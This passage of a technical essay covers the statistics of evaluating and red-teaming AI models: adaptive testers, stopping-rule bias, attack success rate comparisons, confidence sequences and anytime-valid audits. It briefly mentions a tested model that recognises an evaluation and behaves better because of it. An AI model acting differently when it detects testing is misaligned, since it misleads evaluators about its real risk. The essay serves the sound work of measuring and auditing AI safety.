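All these checks can miss changes that are too small to detect with the available data. At a failure rate near 5%, comparing two halves of 500 independent rollouts each has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 4 percentage points or more. As with a biased judge, comparing runs can't reveal a change that affects all of them equally, such as an update to the served model while ten agents run on it in parallel. To detect that, the evaluator would have to compare results by date.

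The most serious gap in these checks is that they can't detect behaviour that hasn't occurred yet. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance per rollout of permanently switching to a strategy that fails half the time. Ten runs of 500 rollouts then have a 37% chance of containing no switch. In that case the early and late segments match, the cumulative sum stays small and $\hat R$ is close to 1. More rollouts make such a miss less likely, but they don't help if the switch depends on something absent from the test, such as access to real customer accounts. *The MCMC convergence graph* notes that MCMC chains often can't move between regions within any feasible run. Statisticians can at least start chains from widely scattered points, but an evaluator who restarts every agent with an empty memory starts every run from the same state.

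## What goes wrong when the tester adapts to earlier results?

Testers who look for rare failures usually vary their tests. In adaptive red-teaming, they use earlier results to choose what to try next, so the measured failure rate can rise or fall even if the model stays the same. Their decisions about when to stop and which results to report can distort the average further.

### The tester as part of the state

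In an adaptive test, the state has to include everything the tester remembers. If the tester keeps a full record, the chain has no equilibrium, because each attempt makes the record longer and the chain never returns to an earlier state. The same is true for an agent that logs every action.

The average score can still converge if the tester uses only a small part of the record to choose each request. Suppose a model fails 2% of requests of one kind and 20% of another (these numbers are invented, as are those in the other examples here unless a source is named). One tester repeats the same kind after a failure and switches after a safe reply. In the long run, this tester sends 45% of requests to the first kind and measures a failure rate of 11.9%. A second tester alternates between the two kinds and measures 11%. A third works out which kind fails more often, stays with it, and approaches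 20%. Each average depends on both the model and how the tester chooses requests, so a tester who is better at finding failures makes the same model look worse.

While the tester is still learning, the combination of tester and model being measured keeps changing. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an attacker model's median success rate rose from 4% in the first training updates to 40% in the last.

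### Stopping at the first success

Many campaigns end as soon as the tester has made the model fail. Let $p$ be the probability of success on each attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. A campaign that needs $N$ attempts has a success rate of $1/N$. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the expected value of this rate:

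$$E\Big[\frac1N\Big]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{p(1-p)^{n-1}}{n}=\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

If the true rate is 10%, the average of the per-campaign rates is about 26%. One campaign in ten succeeds on its first attempt and counts as 100%. A campaign that needs 20 attempts counts as 5%, and the average gives both the same weight. The relative error grows as the true rate falls. At a true rate of 1% the average is about 4.7%, and at 0.1% it is about 0.69%.

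Running more campaigns only narrows the interval around the wrong value. With 100 campaigns, a typical 95% interval is 26% plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, which is far above 10%.

Most of the bias disappears if the evaluator pools the campaigns, dividing the total number of successes by the total number of attempts. Shin and colleagues prove that the expected number of successes equals $p$ times the expected number of attempts. This holds for any stopping rule that uses only past results, provided that the expected number of attempts is finite. They also give an exact formula for the bias of a success rate:

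$$\text{bias}=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{success rate},\ \text{number of attempts})}{E[\text{number of attempts}]}.$$

For a single campaign at $p=0.1$, the covariance is −1.56 and the expected number of attempts is 10, so the bias is 15.6 points. When the evaluator pools more campaigns, the covariance stays close to −0.9 while the number of attempts grows, so the bias falls to about 1 point for ten campaigns and 0.1 points for 100. Leaving out the last attempt, which the stopping rule guaranteed to be a success, removes the remaining bias.

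Pooling works only if the evaluator includes the campaigns that found nothing. The table shows the value each calculation approaches as the number of campaigns grows, assuming a true rate of 10%. In the right-hand column, testers give up if they have found nothing after ten attempts, which happens in 35% of campaigns.

| Calculation | No limit on attempts | Limit of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of per-campaign rates, all campaigns | 25.6% | 23.5% |
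| Average of per-campaign rates, successful campaigns only | 25.6% | 36.1% |
| Pooled attempts, all campaigns | 10% | 10% |
| Pooled attempts, successful campaigns only | 10% | 21.5% |

Pooling also assumes that all campaigns have the same success rate. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of success in half of the campaigns and a 2% chance in the other half, for an average of 26%. The easy campaigns take 2 attempts on average and the hard ones 50, so the pooled rate is only 3.8%, while the average of per-campaign rates is 39%. To estimate the 26% average, the evaluator could use only the first attempt of each campaign, which the stopping rule can't affect.

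Stopping rules can also bias a result downward. Shin and colleagues show that an average is biased upward, or at least never downward, if higher scores make the tester stop sooner. By the same argument, a developer who stops testing as soon as the failure rate looks acceptable will tend to report a rate that is too low. Tava decided to end training based partly on interim results, so it describes the reported confidence intervals as nominal.

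### Choosing what to test next

Statisticians study adaptive choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average results. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that choosing more often what has scored high so far makes the average for every option too low, or at best correct. The theorem requires that raising an option's average never makes the tester less likely to choose it, and that when the tester passes over an option, its scores do not affect which other option the tester chooses next.

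The bias arises because the tester collects more data after unusually many early failures than after unusually few. If a kind of request happens to produce many failures early on, the tester tries it more often, and the later results bring its average failure rate back towards the true rate. If it happens to produce few, the tester moves on and the average stays too low.

Nie and colleagues work out a case with only three tests. The tester tries two options once each and gives the third test to the one that scored higher, or to the first if they tie. If the true rates are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the biases are

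$$-\tfrac12\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\tfrac12\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

When both rates are 10%, the expected averages are 9.6% for the first option and 6.0% for the second.

The effect can be large in a realistic test plan. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts with each kind of request, then 180 more with every kind that produced at least one failure. If the true failure rate is 5% for all of them, 36% of the kinds produce no failure in the first 20 attempts and are reported at 0%, with a zero-width interval. The expected measured failure rate for each kind is 3.4%. The report would show some kinds as apparently safe and others as failing about 5.3% of the time, although their true rates are equal.

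More testing doesn't always remove this bias. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a tester who always chose the option with the highest average sometimes permanently abandoned the best option, so the bias in that option's average levelled off instead of shrinking to zero.

Shin and colleagues warn that the negative bias applies only to an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. Reporting the worst result biases the failure rate upward. If a tester makes 50 attempts with each of 20 kinds of request, all with a true failure rate of 5%, the highest observed rate will be about 11% on average. When a tester adapts which option to try next, when to stop and which option to report, the net bias can have either sign. For one standard algorithm that does all three, Shin and colleagues prove that the average for the reported option is always biased upward.

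### Unbiased but not normal

Weighting the scores corrects the bias if the tester chooses at random with known probabilities. Suppose the tester picks a kind of request with probability $e$, and that kind fails with probability $p$. If each failure of that kind counts as $1/e$ and every other attempt counts as zero, the expected value of an attempt is $e\times p/e=p$. The average over all attempts is therefore an unbiased estimate of $p$, no matter how $e$ depends on earlier results.

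*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows that this average may still not be normally distributed. In its example, two options have the same distribution of results. The experimenter divides the first half of the trials evenly, then gives 90% of the second half to the option that looks better. An option's second-half scores get a weight of $1/0.9$ if it did well in the first half and $1/0.1$ if it did badly. The second half therefore contributes nine times as much variance when the option did badly in the first half, so the average's distribution is a mixture of a narrow one and a wide one.

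The central limit theorem fails because the squared martingale differences from the earlier proof now average out to one of two numbers, depending on chance results in the first half, instead of to a single fixed number.

In this example, the plain average does better than the weighted one. Its bias is less than a quarter of its standard error. A direct calculation shows that the ordinary two-sided 95% interval for one option still has 95% coverage in large samples. Hadad and colleagues note that evaluators can often ignore adaptation if the choice probabilities quickly settle at constant values, but how quickly they settle depends on the unknown differences between options.

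The probabilities of choosing each option may never settle if no option is best. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) covers tests in which these probabilities change only between batches. Thompson sampling, a common rule, picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. If two options have equal rates, random noise determines this probability, even when the batches are very large. Zhang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two sample averages is then not normal even in the limit, so the usual confidence interval can contain the true difference less often than stated. This is a serious problem for an evaluator who wants to show that two kinds of request are equally risky. Exact ties are rare, but a small difference in rates can cause a similar problem in a test of ordinary size.

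Both papers propose remedies. Zhang and colleagues estimate the difference separately within each batch, where the choice probabilities are fixed, and then combine the estimates. This still works if both failure rates change between batches, as long as the difference between them stays the same. Hadad and colleagues give less weight to attempts where the chosen option was unlikely to be picked, so that the total variance no longer depends on chance in the early results. Neither method helps with an option that the tester has stopped trying. Both also suit algorithms better than people, because human red-teamers can rarely say how likely they were to try something else.

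### When adaptation does no harm

Some adaptive procedures converge to the right average. Most MCMC algorithms have settings, such as how far the chain tries to move at each step, and an adaptive algorithm tunes them using its own output. Switching between settings this way can prevent convergence to the right average, even though every fixed setting has the same equilibrium.

Roberts and Rosenthal (2005), in *Coupling and Ergodicity of Adaptive MCMC*, give a counterexample with four states in a row. The algorithm proposes a move and either accepts or rejects it. After an acceptance, the next move can be up to two places, and after a rejection, only one. Suppose that in the long run the chain should spend 1% of its time in state 1 and one millionth of its time in state 2. When moves are limited to one place, the chain can leave state 1 only through state 2, so it rarely leaves. As a result,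 it spends about 95% of its time in state 1, although keeping either limit fixed would give the correct 1%.

They prove that two conditions together prevent such failures. The first, diminishing adaptation, requires the change in the transition rule from one step to the next to shrink to zero. The changes may still add up to an infinite total, as they can if the algorithm adapts at step $n$ with probability $1/n$. The second, containment, requires that the time the chain would take to get close to equilibrium, if the algorithm froze its current setting, stay bounded in probability. This means that for any small probability, there is one limit, the same for every step, that the time exceeds with at most that probability.

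Roberts and Rosenthal prove that averages of bounded scores converge under diminishing adaptation and a stricter form of containment, in which one time limit works for every state and setting. Convergence alone does not give an error bar. *On the ergodicity properties of some adaptive MCMC algorithms* also proves a central limit theorem, but under stronger assumptions.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *The Containment Condition and AdapFail algorithms* (2013) describes a sampler that alternates forever between a working rule and staying where it is. Its adaptation never diminishes, but it still converges, though at half the usual speed. A tester who breaks the conditions may still get an average that converges, but these theorems don't guarantee it.

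Red-teaming can satisfy containment fairly easily. If the evaluator resets the model before each attempt and the tester's strategy is fixed, the attempts are independent and need no time to converge. An agent that keeps its memory between attempts may take very long to converge, as the earlier memory chains did. Limiting the agent's notes to, say, a million entries just to make the state space finite doesn't help. Chotard (2026), in *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound*, points out that convergence has no practical relevance if it depends on a bound the algorithm never reaches.

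Diminishing adaptation is less likely to hold. Rosenthal notes in *Ergodicity of Adaptive MCMC Algorithms* that users of an MCMC algorithm can always enforce it, because they control the adaptation. An evaluator could likewise let a tester revise the strategy less and less often. But a red-teamer who discovers a new weakness after 900 attempts will want to change the whole strategy at once, and a good red-teaming exercise encourages that.

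Both conditions assume that all settings share an equilibrium. This assumption fails even for a tester who meets both conditions, because different strategies have different failure rates and testers adapt in order to find the higher ones. If the strategy eventually settles, the average approaches the failure rate under that final strategy, which may depend on what the tester happened to find early on.

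### Comparing attack success rates

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, and readers compare these rates between models or attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. It must make sense to compare the underlying quantities, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and the measured rates must be valid estimates of those quantities.

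They show how the first condition failed in a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. For the first method, the researchers had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt. For the second, they had scored a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 succeeds with probability

$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 98\%.$$

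The difference in the number of tries could therefore produce a large gap even between two equally good methods.

A best-of-many rate also depends on how successes are spread across prompts. If the average is 20% per response, every prompt might succeed a fifth of the time, or a fifth of the prompts might always succeed. With 49 responses per prompt, the best-of-49 rate is almost 100% in the first case and 20% in the second. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the single-response rate stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as sampling became more random.

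The second condition can fail because of the judge that decides which attacks succeeded. If the true rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts. In one of their examples, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. The measured rates are 60% and 46%.

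Adaptive testers can make judge errors more common. A tester guided by the judge's verdicts will favour whatever the judge marks as a success, including harmless responses that the judge tends to mistake for harmful ones. The false-positive rate may then rise during the search, so a judge that was accurate on ordinary responses may be much less accurate on the ones the tester collects.

### What a clean result is worth

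Red-teamers may reply that they never set out to estimate an average. Adaptive search is meant to find failures, and a confirmed failure is real however the tester found it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and say their argument doesn't apply to red-teaming used as an "existence proof". The problem arises when a developer presents a search that found nothing as evidence of safety.

Kaur shows how to weigh such a result. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a whole campaign finds a failure if the model is unsafe, and $q_0$ the probability if its risk is acceptable. After $n$ independent campaigns without a failure, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

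$$\Big(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\Big)^n .$$

The table applies this to Kaur's illustrative probabilities, which are not measurements of real procedures.

| $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Campaigns without a failure | Odds of "unsafe" fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 (no change) |

One clean campaign of the first type lowers a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to 10%. If a procedure breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure gives no evidence about whether the model is safe, even though its attack success rate is just as high. The value of a null result therefore depends on the gap between $q_1$ and $q_0$, which can't be determined from an attack success rate alone.

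This is also the best statistical argument for adaptive testing. Kaur compares it with a fixed benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% per prompt from one of 0.05%. A clean result on 520 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of only 1.3. The benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, all clean, to match one clean campaign of the first type.

The evaluator has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$. For $q_1$, Kaur recommends a positive control, which runs the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. A few such runs leave $q_1$ very uncertain. If nine out of ten control campaigns find the failure, the exact 95% interval for $q_1$ is 55% to almost 100%. If $q_1$ is 55% and $q_0$ is 10%, one clean campaign only halves the odds. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable, but an upper bound on $q_0$ is enough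 for a cautious calculation. Kaur also warns that if the tested model recognises the evaluation and behaves better because of it, the control overstates how informative a clean result is.

### Freezing the tester before measuring

An evaluator who also wants a failure rate can separate the search from the measurement. The tester first adapts freely. The evaluator then fixes the tester's strategy, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a failure, and runs a fresh test, leaving the search results out of the new average. Roberts and Rosenthal prove the corresponding result for MCMC, that an algorithm which stops adapting at some point converges if it converges under every fixed setting.

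A frozen tester can still react to the model's replies within an attempt, but it must follow the same rule in every attempt and carry nothing over between them. Each attempt gets one score, even if it includes up to 400 calls to the model. If the model is reset and the tasks are newly drawn, the scores are independent and the ordinary intervals apply. If the model keeps its memory between attempts, the evaluator still needs the corrections for serial dependence, but the tester no longer changes the transition rule.

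In the earlier example with 20 equally risky kinds of request, the worst-looking kind appeared to have an 11% failure rate in the search phase. Testing that kind again with 400 fresh attempts would typically give 5% plus or minus 2.1 points. This second phase uses attempts that could have gone toward finding more failures. If an evaluator can't spare them, methods based on betting can account for adaptive choices during the search itself.

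The fresh interval covers the failure rate against this one frozen tester, but another search might have produced a stronger or weaker one. To cover that variation, the evaluator needs independent restarts that also repeat the search. Tava's experiment gives an idea of the spread. In three runs, training raised the attackers' first-attempt success rates against the original, frozen defender by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. The average gain is 72 points, and with only three runs the $t$ interval is plus or minus 31 points.

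## Which intervals stay valid without stationarity?

Restarting the model and the tester together before each run gives an interval for future runs, but it takes many runs and the interval is often wide. An evaluator may have only one run, in which the model changed partway through or the tester kept adapting. That run can still support an interval for a narrower target, the average risk during the run.

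### A target that moves with the run

Let $\mu_i$ be the probability that rollout $i$ fails, given everything that happened before it, and let $\tilde\mu_n$ be the average of these probabilities:

$$\mu_i=E[\,Y_i\mid\text{everything before rollout } i\,],\qquad \tilde\mu_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i .$$

"Everything before" includes the earlier scores, the current model version and the request the tester has just chosen. In the two-state example, $\mu_i$ is 2% after a safe rollout and 62% after a failure. In the example of a model update halfway through, $\mu_i$ is 2% before the update and 8% afterwards, so the average is 5%. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, target the average of the $\mu_i$, which we can call the average conditional risk, and point out that it requires neither independent scores nor a common mean.

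The difference $D_i=Y_i-\mu_i$ has mean zero given the past, so it is a martingale difference. Since martingale differences are uncorrelated, the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y-\tilde\mu_n)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E[\,\mu_i(1-\mu_i)\,].$$

The autocovariances no longer appear. The earlier proof for stationary chains also used martingale differences, but it needed Poisson's equation to connect them to a fixed long-run rate. Here the target includes whatever can be predicted from the past, so the process doesn't have to be stationary, ergodic, or even Markov.

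A normal interval requires the martingale central limit theorem. For bounded scores, the theorem applies if the average of the conditional variances $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$ converges to a fixed positive number $v$, and the interval is then $\bar Y\pm1.96\sqrt{v/n}$. This condition can fail under adaptive testing, as in the earlier example where the average settled at one of two numbers depending on the first half of the trials. Another version of the theorem avoids this problem if we stop the run when the conditional variances add up to a preset total. It requires only that the scores are bounded and that the sum of the conditional variances would eventually exceed any limit if the run continued.

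### Three intervals for the same data

In the two-state example, 95% of rollouts follow a safe one and 5% follow a failure, so

$$v=0.95\times0.02\times0.98+0.05\times0.62\times0.38=0.0304 .$$

With 1,000 rollouts and an average of 5%, we can now compare three margins of error:

| Formula | Variance used | 95% half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average conditional risk, conditional means known | 0.0304 | 1.08 |
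| Independent rollouts | 0.0475 | 1.35 |
| Long-run failure rate | 0.19 | 2.70 |

The first interval is the narrowest because it estimates the average conditional risk in the observed run, which rises and falls with the share of failures. Apart from a small effect at the ends of the run, this target is 2% plus 0.6 times that share. A run with 70 failures has a target of 6.2%, and a run with 30 has a target of 3.8%. When chance raises the average above 5%, the target moves 60% of the way with it, and only the remaining 40% counts as error, which is why 1.08 is 40% of 2.70.

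An evaluator can't use the 1.08 directly, because it depends on every conditional mean, and anyone who knew those could compute the target exactly. The ordinary formula instead estimates $\tilde\mu_n(1-\tilde\mu_n)$, which is at least as large as the average of $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$ because $\mu(1-\mu)$ is concave. For scores of 0 and 1, the usual interval is therefore somewhat too wide for the average conditional risk, with about 98.6% coverage in this example. It covers the long-run rate only about 67% of the time.

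### A bound for every sample size

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality replaces the normal approximation with a bound that holds for every $n$. Given the past, $D_i$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's lemma gives

$$E[\,e^{\lambda D_i}\mid\text{past}\,]\le e^{\lambda^2/8}$$

for any number $\lambda$. Applying this one rollout at a time shows that $E[e^{\lambda(D_1+\dots+D_n)}]\le e^{n\lambda^2/8}$. Markov's inequality then bounds the chance that the sum reaches $s$ by $e^{-\lambda s+n\lambda^2/8}$, which is smallest at $\lambda=4s/n$. Counting both directions,

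$$P\big(|D_1+\dots+D_n|\ge s\big)\le 2e^{-2s^2/n}.$$

Setting the right side to 5% gives a half-width of $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, or 4.3 points for 1,000 rollouts. This is also Hoeffding's width for independent scores. The only assumptions are that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the evaluator fixed $n$ in advance, so the model may change and the tester may adapt. However, the bound ignores how rare failures are, so an average of 5% gets the same margin as an average of 50%.

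### Stopping whenever you like

All the intervals so far require a sample size that doesn't depend on the results. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone who keeps recomputing the usual interval as results arrive can, with probability one, find a moment when it excludes the true value. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the distance between the sample mean and the true mean exceeds any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt n$ infinitely often.

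A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability 95%, all contain their targets. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes this as moving "for all $t$" inside the probability statement. The guarantee therefore holds even if the evaluator checks after every rollout and stops for any reason.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build such sequences from imaginary bets. For each candidate rate $m$, the evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets against $m$ before every rollout. Each score multiplies the money by

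$$1+\lambda_i(Y_i-m),$$

where $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier results and is small enough that the money can't go negative. If the failure probability is always $m$, the game is fair. Suppose the evaluator stops betting on reaching 20 units. The expected amount at that point is still at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This is Ville's inequality. The confidence sequence keeps every $m$ whose game has not yet reached 20 units.

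Suppose an evaluator sees 50 failures in 1,000 rollouts and spreads the starting money evenly over bets on every alternative rate from 0% to 100%. The interval is then 2.8% to 8.0%. But this construction assumes that the failure probability, given the past, is the same at every rollout. In the two-state chain, that probability switches between 2% and 62%, so a bettor who noticed the pattern could make a lot of money betting against 5%, even though 5% is the true long-run rate.

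### Betting on the average conditional risk

A different bet removes that assumption. Choose a fixed $\lambda$ in advance and let rollout $i$ multiply the money by

$$\frac{e^{\lambda Y_i}}{1+\mu_i(e^{\lambda}-1)} .$$

The denominator is the expected value of the numerator given the past, so the game is fair whatever the $\mu_i$ are. For scores between 0 and 1 it is fair or unfavourable, which is all Ville's inequality needs. The evaluator can't see this money because the $\mu_i$ are unknown, but can bound it from below. A product of positive numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal. After $n$ rollouts with $S$ failures, the money is therefore at least

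$$\frac{e^{\lambda S}}{\big(1+\tilde\mu_n(e^{\lambda}-1)\big)^n}.$$

With probability at least 97.5%, this never reaches 40. Solving for $\tilde\mu_n$ gives an upper limit if $\lambda$ is negative and a lower limit if it is positive. With $\lambda=\pm0.4$ and 50 failures in 1,000 rollouts, the interval runs from 3.3% to 7.1%. It is less than half as wide as the Azuma–Hoeffding interval and allows early stopping.

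Its weakness is that a single pair of $\lambda$ values suits only one range of sample sizes. If the average stays at 5%, these limits never get closer together than about 4.1% and 6.0%. Howard and colleagues solve this by averaging the money over many values of $\lambda$. Their best-known version uses the same factor $e^{\lambda D_i-\lambda^2/8}$ as the Azuma–Hoeffding proof, and a normal distribution of $\lambda$ gives the closed form

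$$\text{half-width}=\frac1n\sqrt{\Big(\frac n4+\rho\Big)\ln\frac{n/4+\rho}{0.05^2\,\rho}} .$$

The constant $\rho$ sets the sample size at which the confidence sequence is tightest. With $\rho=30$, which suits 1,000 rollouts, the half-width at that sample size is 4.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the fixed-sample bound. Being able to stop at any time therefore widens the interval by only about 12%. After 100 rollouts the half-width is 19 points instead of 14, and after 10,000 it is 1.6 instead of 1.4.

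Howard and colleagues also derive a confidence sequence that adapts to the observed variance. The evaluator predicts each score before seeing it, and the width depends on the sum of squared prediction errors. In the two-state example, predicting the running average gives about 4.5 points at 1,000 rollouts and 1.1 at 10,000. Predicting 62% after a failure and 2% after a safe rollout reduces the 1,000-rollout figure to 3.9. Poor predictions widen the intervals but don't reduce their coverage.

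For a run without failures, letting $\lambda$ go to minus infinity in the bet above, with a one-sided level of 5%, gives $\tilde\mu_n<1-0.05^{1/n}\approx3/n$. For 1,000 rollouts this limit is 0.3%, with no assumption about clustering. The earlier limits on the long-run rate were much looser, ranging from 0.75% to 5.5% depending on how long bursts of failures last. The results are consistent because the conditional risk in a two-state run without failures is always the chance that a burst begins, so the 0.3% limit leaves out any failures that follow once a burst has begun.

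### Asymptotic confidence sequences

*Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of the central limit theorem for continuous monitoring. It defines an asymptotic confidence sequence as one whose width, divided by that of some exact confidence sequence, converges to 1 with probability one. Its theorem for dependent data applies to $\tilde\mu_n$ if the conditional variances sum to infinity, extreme values are rare enough, and the evaluator has a consistent estimate of the average conditional variance. Bounded scores always meet the second condition once the first holds.

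The formula is the same as for the normal mixture, with the estimated variance in place of 1/4. Tuned for 1,000 rollouts, it gives ±1.7 points in the two-state example if the evaluator estimates the conditional variance well. Using the ordinary variance $\bar Y(1-\bar Y)$ instead gives a more cautious ±2.1 points. Both intervals are approximations that improve as $n$ grows, and their coverage isn't guaranteed at 1,000 rollouts. When failures are this rare, I would prefer the exact interval of 3.3% to 7.1%, since it is hardly any wider than ±1.7 points.

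### Looking for a weak spot instead of an average

The average conditional risk depends on which requests the tester chose, so it can't replace an average over all the requests users might make. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, state outright that arbitrary sampling cannot be used to test a model's average performance, because an adaptive tester looks for difficult cases. They test for something else, a failure mode. This is a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of all inputs and on which the model's average score falls below a threshold. (Higher scores are better in their work.)

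The audit uses two opposed null hypotheses. Under the model's null, no failure mode exists. Under the auditor's null, the auditor's strategy finds a failure mode within $m$ observations and keeps sampling from failure modes after that. Rejecting the model's null means that the model has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's null means that the model has passed this particular audit.

The evidence against each hypothesis is an e-process, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value, if the hypothesis is true, is at most 1 no matter when one stops. One example is the money held in a fair bet. Suppose the threshold is 85% correct and the bet is that the true rate is 65% (an invented figure). Each wrong answer multiplies the money by $0.35/0.15=2.33$ and each correct one by $0.65/0.85=0.76$, so four wrong answers in a row are enough to raise it from 1 to above 20, which rejects the model's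 null hypothesis at the 5% level. More flexible versions estimate the failure rate as they go, or divide the money among bets with different starting points in case the auditor needs time to find the weak spot.

The auditor's null is harder to test. Before observation $m$, an auditor who is about to find a failure mode and one who never will can have identical records. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test at that stage can reject a false null more often than it rejects a true one, so their test begins at observation $m$. The two null hypotheses can't both be true, so the chance of any false rejection stays at 5% without a correction for testing twice. Both can be false, though, if a failure mode exists and the auditor misses it. A pass is evidence that the model has no failure mode only if the auditor is certain to eventually find any that exists, and even then only as $m$ goes to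 infinity.

Their first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated whether a model answered each correctly. The threshold for accuracy on chemistry was 85%, and the flawed versions scored from 25% to 40% for the worst flaw and from 60% to 77% for the mildest. An adaptive auditor chose up to 250 questions in each of 100 runs. The most flexible e-process detected the flaws most often, and an auditor who already knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 questions. Auditors with fixed plans often passed the flawed models because they rarely found the weakness. Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake these passes for robustness. No method reported a failure mode in the sound model, but this was a fairly easy test of the error guarantee because that model's chemistry accuracy was 92% to 96%, well above the threshold.

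The second experiment audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing stability, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor wasn't given the categories but still sampled the less accurate ones far more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84).

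Zhou and colleagues assume that scores are independent and identically distributed given the query. Their guarantee therefore applies when the tester adapts, but not when the model changes or the agent remembers earlier tests.

### Adaptive sampling from a fixed pool

An evaluator who controls the sampling probabilities can estimate an average even when earlier scores influence which items are chosen next. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method for a model fixed before the evaluation and a pool of test items that each have one fixed score. A cheaper model first guesses every score. Each round, the method adds the scores from earlier rounds to the guesses for the remaining items, then corrects this total by adding the newest item's true score minus its guess, divided by the probability of choosing that item. Dividing the corrected total by the number of items gives an estimate whose expected value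 is the pool's average, whatever the earlier rounds found. This property lets the evaluator use betting to construct a confidence interval, which avoids the normal approximation that Hadad and colleagues showed can fail for weighted averages of this kind.

On three benchmarks, the method needed 54% to 62% fewer scored items than betting with uniform sampling to reach a total interval width of 5 points. On the sentiment benchmark SST-2, which has 68,221 items, it scored a median of 3,156, compared with 6,889 for uniform sampling. In a separate simulation, its intervals missed the true value 2.1% of the time at the stopping point. Intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups the items using the same data it then analyses, missed it 16.1% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%.

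Generalising from the pool to a larger population requires randomly drawn items and adds a margin that depends on the pool's size. With the paper's settings, the margin is 0.6 points for SST-2, but it would be 4.7 points for a pool of 1,000 prompts, even after scoring all of them. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) studies a similar problem with a fixed model and question set, and finds that uniform sampling sometimes beats the adaptive rules.

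### Decisions that depend on everything before them

*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) covers runs in which each of an agent's decisions may depend on all earlier results. The run may end at any data-dependent time, and nobody directly observes whether a decision was correct. The target is a weighted total, such as the share of correct decisions in the run, and the evaluator may choose the weights after the run ends.

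For each decision, experiments provide two streams of e-values, which are payoffs with an expected value of at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true. One stream comes from bets against the decision being correct, and the other from bets against its being incorrect. For every possible list of correct and incorrect decisions, the method adds up the money from the bets against that list. It keeps the list if the total is below $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest number of correct decisions among the lists it keeps.

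The bets must share their weights across lists, because the agent's later decisions can depend on earlier evidence. In one example, an agent makes a good change, sees a false alarm and responds with a bad fix. The nominal miss rate is 10%, but intervals with separate weights for each list miss the true total 14.5% of the time, compared with 4.5% for intervals with shared weights.

Cho and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to propose up to 50 changes each to speed up NetworkX, an open-source Python package. Each change built on those the agent had already accepted. If a correct change must cut runtime by at least 5%, the estimated share of correct changes had a lower bound of about 15% for Opus and an upper bound of 11% for Haiku. These figures are bounds on expected values, not ends of confidence intervals, and each agent had only one run. A safety evaluator could define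 "correct" as "did not increase risk", but would need to measure every decision repeatedly and use e-values that are valid given everything that came before.

| Method | What must stay fixed | What may depend on earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | Range of the scores | Model, memory, tester, stopping |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas | Mean score given the past | Other features of the scores, stopping |
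| Zhou and colleagues | Distribution of scores for each query | Tester's choices, stopping |
| *CELEUS* | Model, pool and each item's score | Choice of items, stopping |
| Cho and colleagues | Validity of the evidence about each decision | Agent's decisions, stopping, weights |

### What lies outside the run

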